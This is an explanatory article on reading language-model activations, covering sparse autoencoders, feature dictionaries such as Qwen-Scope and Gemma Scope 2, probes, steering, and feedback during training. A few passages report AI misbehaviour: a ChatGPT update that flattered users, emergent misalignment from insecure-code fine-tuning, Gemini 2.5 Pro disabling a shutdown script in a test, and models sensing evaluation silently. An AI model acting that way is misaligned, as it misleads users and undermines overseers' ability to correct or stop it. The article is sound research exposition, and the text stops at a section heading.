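# Reading the concepts inside language models to guide how they are built

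## What activations are and why developers want to read them

A large language model is a neural network that takes some text and computes a probability for every word or word-piece that could come next. Developers choose a network design, a body of text and a training procedure. The procedure adjusts billions of internal numbers, called weights, until the predictions are good, so nobody writes the rules the model follows. On Lorica's podcast *Generative AI in the Real World*, Emmanuel Ameisen of the AI company Anthropic describes such models as "almost grown". His team studies them much as a biologist studies a mouse, by switching parts off and seeing what stops working.

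This kind of study is called interpretability, and most of it has been done on finished models. Some researchers now try to read a model's internal state during training, and to use what they find to choose training data and correct the training as it goes. Advocates of this approach claim that model building could stop being trial and error. Judging that claim requires some knowledge of what a model's internal state contains.

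### One sentence through a transformer

Nearly all current language models use a design called the transformer. Software called a tokenizer first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For example, "The last ferry to Dover leaves at" might become seven tokens, one for each word. The model then looks up each token's list of numbers in a table. In Qwen3-8B, a fairly small open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, each list has 4,096 numbers (Qwen Team, 2026, *Qwen-Scope*).

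The seven lists then go through 36 layers, one after another. Each layer has two parts. The first, attention, lets every position draw on the positions before it, so the list at "at" can take in something from "ferry" and "leaves". The second, a multilayer perceptron or MLP, works on each position separately. It consists of thousands of simple units called neurons, each of which responds to some pattern in the numbers it receives. Neither part replaces the list. Each computes a correction and adds it on:

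$$x \leftarrow x + \mathrm{Attention}(x), \qquad x \leftarrow x + \mathrm{MLP}(x)$$

(The formula leaves out some rescaling, and attention also takes the earlier positions as input.) Researchers call this running sum the residual stream. Its value for one token at one layer is an activation. After the last layer, the model turns the list at the final position into a score for every token in its vocabulary. It converts the scores into probabilities and picks a token, perhaps "six". Then it adds "six" to the text and repeats the process.

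Half a sentence about a ferry produces just over a million numbers (4,096 for each of seven tokens at each of 36 layers), and a developer can save them all. David Bau, who studies neural networks at Northeastern University, tells Mounk in *David Bau on How—and Whether—Artificial Intelligence Thinks* that neuroscientists may need five years to record a handful of neurons, while a computer scientist can record billions of signals in minutes. Working out what the numbers mean is harder. Bau splits that problem into two questions, what information the pattern contains and which part of that information the network uses. An activation might record that the ferry text is in British English without this affecting the next word, and a developer who assumed that it did would look for a fault in the wrong place.

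### What a developer can see from outside

Development begins with data collection. At this stage the developer can check where the text comes from, how much of it repeats, and which languages it is in, but can only guess what a model will learn from it.

Pre-training comes next and uses most of the data. The model predicts each token from the ones before it, and training lowers the loss. The loss is the average of $-\log p$, where $p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. The developer watches the loss fall and tests checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training. Because the loss is an average over so much text, it can hide large improvements in rare skills. Suppose a skill matters for one token in 100,000, and the probability the model gives to the right answer there rises from 1% to 90%. The loss drops by $\ln 90 / 100{,}000$, or about 0.000045,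 which is too small to see on a chart.

The later stages, together called post-training, turn a predictor of text into an assistant. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT) the model trains on example prompts with the desired answers, and again the developer sees a loss and some sample outputs. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses pairs of answers to the same prompt, a preferred one $y^+$ and a rejected one $y^-$, and minimises

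$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(y^+)}{\pi_0(y^+)} - \log\frac{\pi(y^-)}{\pi_0(y^-)}\right]\right)$$

Here $\pi$ is the probability under the model being trained, $\pi_0$ is the probability under a frozen copy from before this training, $\sigma$ is a function that maps any number into the range from 0 to 1, and $\beta$ is a constant that sets how strongly the new model is kept close to the frozen copy. Training raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, compared with the frozen copy, and the developer can watch this gap widen. But two answers usually differ in many ways (length, warmth, accuracy, the number of bullet points), and the developer can't tell from the gap which difference the model learned. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, a grader scores them, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The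 developer sees the average score and many transcripts.

Finally, evaluation consists of benchmark scores, attempts to provoke bad behaviour, and the impressions of human testers. The usual example of how this can fail is OpenAI's April 2025 update to ChatGPT, which flattered users excessively and encouraged impulsive decisions. Eric Ho, chief executive of the interpretability start-up Goodfire, writes in *On Optimism for Interpretability* that some expert testers had felt beforehand that something was "off", but that the problem became plain only when users complained. Ho, whose company sells tools for reading a model's internals, thinks such tools might have turned the testers' unease into a specific finding, and he may be right.

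### Concepts as directions

Reading an activation would be easy if each of its 4,096 numbers stood for one thing. In general they don't. The working assumption of much of the field, the linear representation hypothesis, is that a concept corresponds to a direction in the space of activations, in other words to a particular pattern across many of the numbers. Anthropic adopted it for its study of the model Claude 3 Sonnet, in a passage that *Easily Interpretable Summary of New Interpretability Paper* quotes. On this view an activation is roughly a weighted sum

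$$x \approx a_1 d_1 + a_2 d_2 + a_3 d_3 + \dots$$

where each $d_i$ is the direction for one concept and $a_i$ is how strongly that concept is present. Most of the $a_i$ are zero at any one moment.

If this is right, adding a multiple of $d_i$ to the residual stream should make the model behave as if the concept were more present, and subtracting it should do the reverse. *Qwen-Scope* describes a case in which a Qwen3 model, prompted in English, switched to Chinese halfway through its answer. The researchers found a strongly active direction associated with Chinese text and suppressed it, and the model then answered entirely in English. This is a single case, picked as an illustration, but it bears on Bau's second question because suppressing the direction changed what the model wrote.

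A space of 4,096 dimensions has room for only 4,096 directions at right angles to each other, and a language model surely represents more concepts than that. The proposed explanation is superposition, in which the network fits in extra concepts by letting their directions overlap a little. *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* illustrates this with two neurons and five concepts arranged around a pentagon. "Dog" is represented by the first neuron at half strength and the second inactive, and "apple" by the first at full strength and the second at half. This overlap can cause confusion, since "dog" and "heart" together may look like "apple".

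In two dimensions, the concepts interfere heavily. Five evenly spaced directions are 72 degrees apart, so a concept at full strength registers at 31% on its neighbour's direction (the cosine of 72 degrees). The interference is much smaller in high-dimensional space. Two random directions in $n$ dimensions typically overlap by about $1/\sqrt{n}$, which for 4,096 dimensions is 1/64, or 1.6%. If $k$ unrelated concepts are present at once at equal strength, their overlaps add up to noise of about $\sqrt{k}/64$ on any other direction, which is 11% for 50 concepts but 100% for 4,096. So the packing works as long as few concepts are active at a time. This condition, called sparsity, also makes it feasible to separate the concepts again. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) did this for a tiny one-layer transformer with a sparse autoencoder, a small extra network that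 learns a dictionary of directions.

Support for superposition came partly from neurons that seemed to respond to several unrelated things. The best-known one is in InceptionV1, an image-recognition network from 2014, and responds to cat faces and the fronts of cars. In October 2026 Nick Cammarata, now at Goodfire and a co-author of the 2020 paper that made this neuron famous, published an essay arguing that he and others had misread it, and that it responds to a V shape shared by cats and cars seen at the right angle. HeadTopics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions* notes that he revised the essay on 30 October to make clear that the neuron does still detect cats and cars. Cammarata thinks that most neurons that seem to mix unrelated things began by detecting one thing and then came to detect related ones. For example, one neuron in a language model first detected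 the letters "iy", then "diy", then "do it yourself".

In 2023, at OpenAI, he could interpret 1.7% of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL, an early model. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that he now finds one main meaning in about 70% of a random sample of 500. His preliminary estimate for the newer Qwen3-32B is near 90%. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *I Can See Everything*, warns against treating 1.7% and 90% as before-and-after measurements on the same scale. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability at Google DeepMind, objects that the essay is too lenient about what counts as a single meaning, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'*. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that people understand less than 0.01% of how top models work, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), which cites MIT Technology Review's coverage.

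Cammarata is not alone, though. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that a model's MLP neurons are as sparse a set of units as those a sparse autoencoder learns. *The 'strong' feature hypothesis could be wrong*, from Google DeepMind's own team, questions the strongest version of the direction picture. This matters less to a developer than one might think, because each neuron also adds to the residual stream along its own fixed direction. If Cammarata is right, some of the directions worth reading are already there and can be found without a learned dictionary.

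### The argument for feedback during training

In *Intentionally designing the future of AI* (February 2026), Thomas McGrath of Goodfire argues for using such readings during development. He writes that developers today train a model, evaluate it, change something in the hope that it helps, and train again. In control theory, which he draws on, a process that runs without checking its results is called open-loop. An oven on a timer works this way, while an oven with a thermostat is closed-loop because it measures the temperature and adjusts. Training is mostly open-loop, and McGrath thinks that readings of activations could provide the measurements needed to make it closed-loop.

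His worked example is a text in which a model does simple arithmetic while talking like a pirate. Train on many such texts and the model gets better at arithmetic; it also learns to talk like a pirate all the time. Ordinary training accepts both lessons together. But for each text the procedure computes a gradient, which shows how small changes would raise or lower the loss, and McGrath breaks this into contributions from individual features (directions that a reading method treats as units of meaning). The score for feature $i$ is

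$$s_i = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} a_{i,t}\,(d_i \cdot g_t)$$

where $T$ is the number of tokens, $a_{i,t}$ the strength of the feature at token $t$, $d_i$ its direction and $g_t$ the gradient in the residual stream at that token. Pirate features score high. So do some that nobody would have guessed, such as encouraging language and sentences that begin with "So". With the list in hand, a developer who wants the arithmetic alone could block the rest, and one could imagine a second language model making that choice for every training example according to written principles.

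McGrath says that simply deleting the pirate direction from the gradient doesn't block pirate talk, because training on the data still favors it and the model learns another way to represent it. He says that other algorithms succeed, but for the pirate text he shows only the decomposition of the gradient, not a model trained with the correction. He also grants that this is a toy problem, which a developer could solve with DPO on paired answers. The method would need to work on problems where nobody knows in advance which pairs to write. Reinforcement learning is the extreme case, because the training text does not exist until the model produces it.

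McGrath acknowledges that current tools capture some kinds of structure poorly and that his present techniques shape only fairly simple behaviours. The meaning of a feature can also drift during training, so a week-old dictionary of features can become inaccurate. Developers who use a reading method to train a model can no longer treat that method as an independent check on the result. McGrath suggests training with one family of tools and testing with another, but he calls all such solutions hypothetical and adds that the most successful tools share assumptions and so might fail together.

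### Who is working on it

Goodfire has made this programme its business. It raised $50 million in April 2025 from investors including Anthropic, according to SVDaily's *Goodfire Lands $50 Million Series A* (2025). It raised a further $150 million in February 2026 at a valuation of $1.25 billion, according to the text of SVDaily's *AI Research Lab Goodfire Scores $125 Million* (2026), although the headline gives a lower amount. In April 2026 the company launched Silico, a platform for outside developers. Its product page, *Build AI models the way you write software*, advertises an automated agent that plans and runs experiments on a customer's model, health checks for problems such as undertraining, and tools for tracing failures to their causes. The page gives no measurements to support these claims.

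Alibaba's Qwen team has gone furthest in publishing such tools for its own models. In May 2026 it released feature dictionaries for every layer of seven models, and complained that researchers mostly use such dictionaries to describe finished models. Anthropic and Google DeepMind also have interpretability teams. Neuronpedia, a public site for browsing features, includes OpenAI transformers whose weights are mostly zero, which makes their workings easier to trace, as well as dictionaries from Goodfire, Alibaba and independent researchers. University groups contribute much of the theory, such as the account of superposition in *From superposition to sparse codes* (Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues, 2025). But the field is small, and Ho guessed in 2025 that fewer than 150 people in the world worked on interpretability full time.

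### A science without reading concepts

Even if model building needs more science, that science may not have to involve reading activations. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, agree that developers found today's training methods largely by trial and error. They propose a "learning mechanics", a mathematical theory of the training process that predicts coarse totals and averages. Parts of it are already in use, and they don't require developers to know what any activation means. Scaling laws, for instance, describe how loss falls as models grow, typically in a form like $L(N) = E + A/N^{\alpha}$ for a model with $N$ weights. Developers fit the constants on small models and use the laws to decide in advance how to divide a computing budget. Other results let them tune settings on a small model and carry them over to a large one.

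Both camps cite the steam engine, which came before thermodynamics. Ho uses it to argue that the science of AI is still to come. Simon and colleagues also use it, and it seems to suit them better, since thermodynamics succeeded by working with temperature and pressure without tracking individual molecules.

Controlled experiments on behaviour are also science. A developer can train two copies of a model on data that differ in one ingredient and compare what they do. McGrath's best evidence that data carry hidden lessons, the work on "emergent misalignment" by Owain Evans's group, came from such experiments. The researchers fine-tuned models on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, and then asked them about other things. A test written for flattery might also have caught the ChatGPT problem without examining the model's internals.

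Simon and colleagues expect the two approaches to help each other, with interpretability as the biology of deep learning and their own theory as its physics. That seems a fair division, because the outside methods have gaps. A scaling law predicts an average, so developers can't use it to predict whether a model will flatter people. A behavioural experiment requires at least one training run and tests only for what somebody thought to look for. Reading activations would have to take less compute than that, or reveal lessons in the data that nobody had thought to test for.

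## Decomposing activations into features

The sparse autoencoder (SAE) is the most common tool for splitting an activation into a few directions from a learned dictionary. Training finds directions that can closely rebuild each activation when a few are combined. It does this without a list of concepts to look for, so someone has to work out afterwards what each direction means. Most of the work comes at the start, when the developer runs the model over a large body of text, saves the activations and fits the dictionary to them. Reading a new text then takes one pass through the model and a little extra arithmetic.

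### How the training works

The developer picks a layer, runs the language model over millions or billions of tokens, and records the residual stream at that layer for every token. The language model's weights stay fixed throughout. The activations usually need rescaling, because their typical size can differ by several orders of magnitude from one layer to another. For this reason, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) divide each layer's activations by a fixed number in *Gemma Scope 2*, Google DeepMind's account of a large set of SAEs.

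For each activation $x$, the SAE computes one score per dictionary entry, keeps the $k$ highest scores and sets the rest to zero. This half of the network is the encoder:

$$a = \mathrm{TopK}\big(W_{\mathrm{enc}}(x - b)\big)$$

The decoder then adds up the directions that survived, each multiplied by its score:

$$\hat{x} = b + W_{\mathrm{dec}}\,a = b + \sum_i a_i d_i$$

Each row of $W_{\mathrm{enc}}$ is a detector for one feature, and the matching column of $W_{\mathrm{dec}}$ is that feature's direction $d_i$. The vector $b$ is a learned offset. The loss is the squared distance between the activation and its reconstruction:

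$$L = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2$$

Training adjusts the detectors, the directions and the offset to lower this loss on a few thousand activations at a time. Teams usually fix the length of every direction at 1 so the scores of different features are comparable.

The TopK rule for language models comes from Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, who worked at OpenAI. Earlier SAEs, including the one in *Towards Monosemanticity*, had no fixed $k$. They kept every positive score and added a charge for activity, the L1 penalty, to the loss:

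$$a = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_{\mathrm{enc}}(x - b) + b_{\mathrm{enc}}\big), \qquad L = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i |a_i|$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. A larger $\lambda$ leaves fewer features active, but the developer has to find the right value by trial and error. The penalty also grows with a feature's strength, so it pushes every strength below its proper value. Gao and colleagues found that TopK avoids this shrinkage and reconstructs activations more accurately at the same sparsity, by a margin that grows with dictionary size.

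Gemma Scope 2 uses a different rule, JumpReLU, in which each feature is active only when its value exceeds its own learned threshold. The loss penalizes the number of active features, regardless of their strength. Because that number changes in jumps, it has no useful gradient, so training uses an approximate one near each threshold.

### A case with three numbers

Suppose the activation is $(1.2, 1.6, 1.9)$ and the dictionary has four directions, the three axes and $(0.6, 0.8, 0)$. The offset is zero, and each feature's score is its dot product with the activation. The axes score 1.2, 1.6 and 1.9. The fourth direction scores $0.6 \times 1.2 + 0.8 \times 1.6 = 2.0$.

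With $k = 2$, the SAE keeps the fourth direction at 2.0 and the third axis at 1.9. The reconstruction is

$$2.0 \times (0.6, 0.8, 0) + 1.9 \times (0, 0, 1) = (1.2, 1.6, 1.9)$$

which is exact. With $k = 1$, only the fourth direction survives, the last coordinate is missing, and the squared error is $1.9^2 = 3.61$.

Here, $k = 3$ would give a worse reconstruction than $k = 2$. The SAE would add the second axis at 1.6, although the fourth direction already covers that part of the activation, and the result would be $(1.2, 3.2, 1.9)$ with a squared error of 2.56. Partly for this reason, a real SAE has detectors separate from its directions. Training can make a detector respond less to whatever another feature already covers.

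The L1 penalty also favours the same pair of features. The three axes together rebuild the activation exactly too, but their strengths sum to 4.7, against 3.9 for the pair, so the pair has the lower penalty. With $\lambda = 0.4$, the penalty also shrinks the strengths that minimise the loss from 2.0 and 1.9 to 1.8 and 1.7.

If every feature has a threshold of 1.8, the SAE keeps the same pair. If the activation is halved, all four scores fall below 1.8 and no features remain active, while TopK with $k = 2$ would still keep two. A threshold therefore lets the number of active features vary from token to token, whereas TopK uses the same number for a comma as for the last word of a legal argument.

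### Choosing the layer, the width, the sparsity and the text

Developers with the resources to decompose only one layer usually choose one in the middle or later part of the model. Gao and colleagues wanted a layer that held many features but did not yet specialise in predicting the next token, so they chose one five-sixths of the way through GPT-4 and one three-quarters of the way through the much smaller GPT-2. Training can fail on very late layers. In *Towards Atoms of Large Language Models* (2025), it failed on layers 30 and 31 of Llama 3.1-8B, the last two, because of unusually large activations.

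Width is the number of directions in the dictionary. A wider dictionary has room for rarer and finer concepts, and it reconstructs activations more accurately. In *Scaling Laws for SAE Training Data*, Koriagin, Balagansky and Gavrilov (2026) measured this improvement on the middle of Llama-3.1 8B with $k = 32$. Explained variance, the share of the activations' variation around their average that the reconstruction reproduces, was 65% with 16,000 directions and rose by two or three points with each doubling, to 72% at 128,000. Gao and colleagues' widest dictionary, for GPT-4, had 16 million directions and was trained on 40 billion tokens. They found that the number of tokens an SAE needs before it stops improving grows roughly as the width to the power 0.65, so a dictionary 16 times as wide needs about six times as many tokens. They also found that larger language models need wider dictionaries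 for the same accuracy.

A dictionary can have low error and still be useless, though. Gao and colleagues point out that with an unlimited dictionary and $k = 1$, an SAE could store a separate direction for every activation and rebuild them all perfectly. Each feature would then fire on only one activation in one text, so it would describe nothing general.

$k$ has no safe default either. Raising it improves reconstruction, but the features then fit simple descriptions less well, and the learned directions can become wrong. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, cites an experiment on artificial data built from 128 known features. TopK recovered 98.4% of them with $k = 20$ and only 23.4% with $k = 50$. Nobody knows the true number of active concepts in a language model, so developers can at best train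 at several values and compare the results.

The training text limits which features the dictionary can contain. If a feature occurs with probability $p$ at each token, and the tokens are independent, a collection of $U$ activations misses it entirely with probability $(1-p)^U$. For a feature that occurs once in 10 million tokens, the probability of missing it is 37% with 10 million activations and 2% with 40 million. This is a rough guide because tokens in real documents are far from independent, as Koriagin and colleagues note. A single occurrence would also hardly be enough to learn a feature from. The choice of text matters most for behaviour that is rare in ordinary web pages. For *Under the Hood of a Reasoning Model*, Goodfire trained two SAEs on the 671-billion-parameter reasoning model DeepSeek R1, one using a custom reasoning dataset and the other using a large set of mathematics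 problems. A developer who wants to read a customer-service model should probably include conversations with customers in the SAE's training text.

### Faults to watch for

**Dead features.** TopK trains a direction only when its score is among the $k$ highest, so a direction that starts in a poor position may never be trained. Gao and colleagues found that up to 90% of a dictionary could die this way, counting a feature as dead if it was inactive for 10 million tokens. Anthropic's largest dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet had 34 million entries, of which 12 million were alive. Gao and colleagues reduced the problem by starting each detector as a copy of its own direction and adding an auxiliary loss that trains dead features to reconstruct whatever the live ones missed. With these changes, 7% of the features in their 16-million-feature dictionary were dead. The changes help less at very low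 $k$. *SynthSAEBench* (2026), a test of SAEs on artificial data, still found more dead features when only 15 were active at a time. Most of them fired occasionally, but too rarely to count as alive.

**Extremely large activations.** In many models, a few coordinates take huge values on certain tokens. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, found that in the middle layers of ten models these values put between 70% and 99.9% of all variance along a single direction. An SAE can score very well on total variance explained by reproducing that direction almost perfectly, even if it reconstructs everything else badly. In Qwen-2.5-7B, for example, the SAEs explained 99.96% of the variance overall but left 33% of the variance outside the dominant direction unexplained.

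The same direction also interferes with attempts to find the most important features, meaning those whose removal most damages the model's predictions. In GPT-2, an average of 47 of the top 50 had no counterpart in a second SAE that differed only in its random starting point, compared with about 27 for 50 features picked at random. Delisle and Tan trace this to the TopK rule. An SAE can build the dominant direction from one feature that points along it, or from several that point partly along it and whose sideways parts cancel. TopK does not favor either option, so each run arrives at a different set of features. The older L1 penalty is larger for the second option, and when they added a small one to TopK on GPT-2, the share of top features that recurred rose from 6.4% to 94.9% with almost no loss of accuracy. Delisle and Tan's remedy is to remove the dominant direction before training and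 add it back to the reconstruction. This cut the error on the remaining variance by 33.9% for Qwen-2.5-7B, but by less than 5% for the other models they tested.

**Reconstruction error.** Even a good SAE reconstructs activations imperfectly, and how large the error seems depends heavily on the measure. Gao and colleagues replaced GPT-4's activations at one layer with their SAE's reconstructions and measured how well the model still predicted text. On a common measure, which compares the damage with that of removing the activation entirely, the SAE preserved 98.2% of the model's performance. But removing the residual stream leaves the model unable to function, so almost any reconstruction scores well on this measure. By a stricter comparison, the altered GPT-4 predicted text about as well as a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's computing power. A developer who wants to edit one feature can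 avoid adding this damage by using a method Lamsiyah and colleagues describe, which leaves the original activation in place and adds only the change in that feature's contribution.

**Splitting and absorption.** As a dictionary grows, one broad feature often splits into several narrower ones, so the number of features for a topic depends on the chosen width. Absorption is a related fault. In the example with three numbers, suppose the first axis stands for "ferry", the second for "timetable" and the fourth direction for "ferry timetable". With $k = 2$ the reconstruction is perfect, but the "ferry" feature is off even though the text is about a ferry. A developer who searched a dataset by that feature would miss the text. McDougall and colleagues trained with Matryoshka, a nested method meant to keep broad features whole, but they still list splitting as an open problem and ask whether the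 method solves it. Whether a particular split reflects the model's own units is a separate question, discussed further with labels.

### Qwen-Scope and Gemma Scope 2

Few developers train an SAE for every layer of a model when someone has already released a set. *Qwen-Scope* provides 14 groups of SAEs for seven of Alibaba's models, which range from 1.7 billion to 35 billion parameters. Each group has one SAE for each layer of one model, all with the same width and value of $k$. Each model has two groups, and the seven models have 272 layers in total, which makes 544 SAEs.

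For the five ordinary models, the width is 16 times the number of coordinates in the activation, so Qwen3-8B, with 4,096 coordinates, has dictionaries of about 64,000 directions. Each of these models has dictionaries with $k = 50$ and $k = 100$ at the same width, so a user can compare the two directly. The other two models are mixtures of experts, which use only part of their weights for each token. For these, Alibaba paired a width of 32,000 with $k = 50$ and a width of 128,000 with $k = 100$. A user who finds a difference between those two dictionaries can't tell whether width or sparsity caused it.

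The training text was half a billion tokens sampled from the models' own pre-training data, according to Alibaba Cloud. The Qwen team says it added the auxiliary loss from Gao and colleagues at a weight of 1/32 to prevent dead features, and it reports that nearly all the finished SAEs have a negligible number of them. It says it also discarded extremely large activations, which were most frequent in Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-8B and occurred especially at the first token of a text. The filter is a sensible precaution, but Delisle and Tan's results give some reason to check whether it worked. When they left out the first token, the dominant direction's share of variance fell from 97% to 3% in Llama-3.1-8B but stayed at 99.7% in Qwen-2.5-7B. They did not test Qwen3, and the Qwen team's filter works by size instead of position, so it may well have removed the problem. Measuring the error outside the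 dominant direction would show whether it did.

Gemma Scope 2 covers Google's Gemma 3 models, and differs in scope as much as in method:

| | Qwen-Scope | Gemma Scope 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 7, from 1.7B to 35B parameters | 5 sizes, from 270M to 27B, each as base and chat model |
| Places read in each layer | Residual stream | Residual stream, attention output, MLP output |
| Widths | 32K to 128K | 16K and 256K at every layer; up to 1 million at four layers |
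| Active features | Exactly 50 or 100 at most | About 10 or 100 on average; also 50 and 150 at four layers |
| Rule for sparsity | TopK | JumpReLU |
| Text | Pre-training data | Pre-training data, then chat for the chat models |

The most important difference for a developer is probably the treatment of chat models. Every model in Qwen-Scope except Qwen3.5-27B is a base model, from before post-training. McDougall and colleagues made a second version of each Gemma SAE for the chat model. They took user prompts from public datasets, had Gemma write the answers, and continued training the base model's SAE on the resulting activations. Their release also includes transcoders, which imitate what an MLP computes instead of rebuilding a single activation, and crosscoders, which share one dictionary across several layers.

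According to Google DeepMind's *Announcing Gemma Scope 2*, the team has given fundamental work on tools like SAEs a lower priority. McDougall and colleagues are more interested in real tasks, such as debugging strange behaviour, than in new designs. That seems reasonable, since two large sets of dictionaries are free to download and people still disagree about how to judge their quality.

### What collecting activations costs

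A developer can compute activations as the SAE needs them or save them to disk first. Computing them as needed takes little storage, but the language model has to run again for every new dictionary. Saving them lets many dictionaries share one run, but the files are very large. For Qwen3-8B, the activations for half a billion tokens, stored at two bytes per number, take up about 4 terabytes for one layer and 147 terabytes for all 36. *CLT-Forge* (2026), a software library for training transcoders that span layers, reduces storage by a factor of up to 3.6 by rounding each number to eight bits and compressing the result.

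Koriagin and colleagues found a larger saving. They held the total amount of training fixed and varied how many different activations it used, repeating a small collection many times or using a large one once. Very small collections produced poor dictionaries, even with the extra repetition, but quality soon levelled off as the collections grew. With training on 1.28 billion activations in total, a dictionary of 16,000 directions came within half a point of the best explained variance using only 20 million different activations, each repeated 64 times. The number needed doubled with each doubling of width, up to 160 million for 128,000 directions. Quality levelled off in the same way in other layers, in three Qwen3 models, and on mathematics and code. Absorption, however, grew somewhat worse with more varied data in the two wider dictionaries they checked, which is another reason not to judge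 an SAE by reconstruction alone. If the numbers carry over to Qwen3-8B, 80 million activations would be enough for a dictionary of 64,000 directions, and the 147 terabytes would shrink to about 24.

The main difficulty with the largest models is speed. Goodfire's *Interpretability Infrastructure at Frontier Scale* describes collecting activations from Kimi K2 Thinking, a trillion-parameter open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Goodfire wanted activations from one layer for 3 billion tokens, which would take nearly a year at 100 tokens per second, the company's figure for a naive approach. It adapted software built for serving models to customers and ran the model only on existing text. This is faster because a model can read all the tokens of a text in parallel but has to write new ones one by one. Goodfire also moved activations off the graphics processors (GPUs) in the background,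 so that the model didn't have to wait for the disks. It reports 14,000 tokens per second on a machine with eight GPUs, and six hours for the whole job on ten such machines. That is 480 GPU-hours, a tiny fraction of the compute needed to train a trillion-parameter model. The compressed activations took up about 33 terabytes.

Those figures cover one layer of one version of the model and exclude training the SAE. For broader coverage, Google DeepMind (2025) reports that Gemma Scope 2 involved storing about 110 petabytes of data, more than 3,000 times Goodfire's total, for models no larger than 27 billion parameters. Its SAEs and related tools have over a trillion parameters in total. Even one set of SAEs for Qwen3-8B, with two 4,096 by 65,536 matrices for each of 36 layers, has about 19 billion parameters, more than twice as many as the model itself.

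A developer who wants readings throughout training has to repeat some of this work whenever the model changes. Starting from the previous dictionary helps. McDougall and colleagues found that the chat versions of their SAEs trained faster from the base versions than from scratch, and they cite earlier DeepMind work in which most features carried over from the base model to the chat model.

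## Choosing a method for reading activations

A developer who wants to detect French text can collect French and English examples and look for the difference in their activations. This doesn't work for finding out what a million training documents have in common, because the developer doesn't know in advance which examples to collect. SAEs suit that task because they can be trained without a list of concepts. But most published tests of SAEs measure how well they detect known concepts, where they usually do worse than simpler methods.

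### Detecting a property that has a name

Suppose a developer wants to detect requests for medical advice. They run the model on requests with and without this property and save the activations at one layer. The simplest method, difference of means, averages each group and subtracts:

$$w = \bar{h}^{+} - \bar{h}^{-}$$

The score of a new activation $h$ is the dot product $h \cdot w$. A linear probe scores activations the same way, but training chooses the $w$ that best separates the two groups. The probe turns the score into a probability $p = \sigma(h \cdot w + b)$, and training adjusts $w$ and $b$ to lower $-\log p$ for examples with the property and $-\log(1-p)$ for examples without it.

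The two methods can find different directions. In a simplified example, each activation has only two numbers. Medical content adds 2 to the first number. Formal language adds the same amount to both numbers, though the amount varies between texts, and it is equally common in medical and non-medical texts. The difference of means is $(2, 0)$, so a formal text scores high whether or not it is medical. A probe can learn $(1, -1)$, which cancels the formality and separates the groups perfectly. But this direction is worse for steering, because adding it also lowers the second number, which medical content doesn't change.

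*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared these methods with SAEs on 500 concepts in two of Google's Gemma 2 chat models. The concepts came from the published labels of SAE features. Each concept had 144 training examples, which cost less than a cent to generate with a language model. The test passages included traps, such as words related to the concept but used in another sense. The paper measured detection by AUROC, the chance that a passage with the concept scores higher than one without it. Guessing gives 0.5.

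| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Prompting a language model | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| SAE feature, chosen with the training examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Word counts | 0.914 | not tested |
| SAE feature, chosen by its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |

The fourth row explains most of the result in the last row, which is the usual evidence against SAEs. When Wu and colleagues ignored the features' labels and picked whichever feature best separated the training examples, the SAE closed about nine-tenths of its gap to difference of means. The dictionary usually contained a good detector under some other label, but finding it required the same labelled examples that a probe needs.

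### When reading the text is enough

For detection, the prompting row describes a language model that read each passage and rated how strongly the concept was present. It came within about 0.01 of the best methods without access to activations. Even counting words worked well, partly because passages written by a language model have statistical quirks that make them easy to identify. A developer who wants to sort documents by topic, tone or language should probably start by asking a language model to read them.

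Calling a model on every document takes the least work to set up of any method, but it can use a lot of compute. A probe on a model that is already running adds only one dot product per token, which is 4,096 multiplications for a model like Qwen3-8B. Probes are therefore a good option for checking every request to a deployed model.

Text can also be enough to explain strange behaviour. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, which Neel Nanda's team at Google DeepMind published in late 2025, describes a test in which Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down. The team read the model's written reasoning, without examining its activations, and found that the behaviour came from confusion between two conflicting instructions, to finish its mathematics problems and to allow the shutdown. When they added to the prompt that shutdown took priority, the model always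 complied.

Activations are worth reading when what we want to detect leaves no trace in the text. For example, a model may represent internally that it is being tested without writing so, or two models may represent the same document differently.

### Steering, and what later work changed

To get the scores in the steering column, Wu and colleagues added a multiple of each direction to the activations while the model answered ordinary instructions. A language model then rated each answer from 0 to 2 for presence of the concept, relevance to the instruction, and fluency. The score was the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so a zero on any of them made it zero. Telling the model in its prompt to include the concept worked far better than any direction in the table. The probe steered worst, although it was one of the best detectors. The example with two numbers gives one possible reason.

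In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) argue that SAEs can steer better than this test suggested. They used a supervised procedure to select and label the features, and report steering performance close to that of LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added weights. This large improvement suggests that much of the SAEs' weak performance came from how people chose features rather than from the directions themselves. Still, LoRA averaged only 0.615 in *AxBench*, well below prompting, and a supervised procedure needs labeled data, which SAEs otherwise conveniently avoid.

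Other evidence still favours the simpler direction. Lamsiyah and colleagues cite CLaS-Bench, a test of how well methods make Llama-3.1-8B answer in a chosen language. Difference of means on the raw activations scored 84.5, against 42.3 for a version built from SAE features. The two versions used different layers, so the SAE may not account for the whole gap.

### SAE features as inputs to a probe

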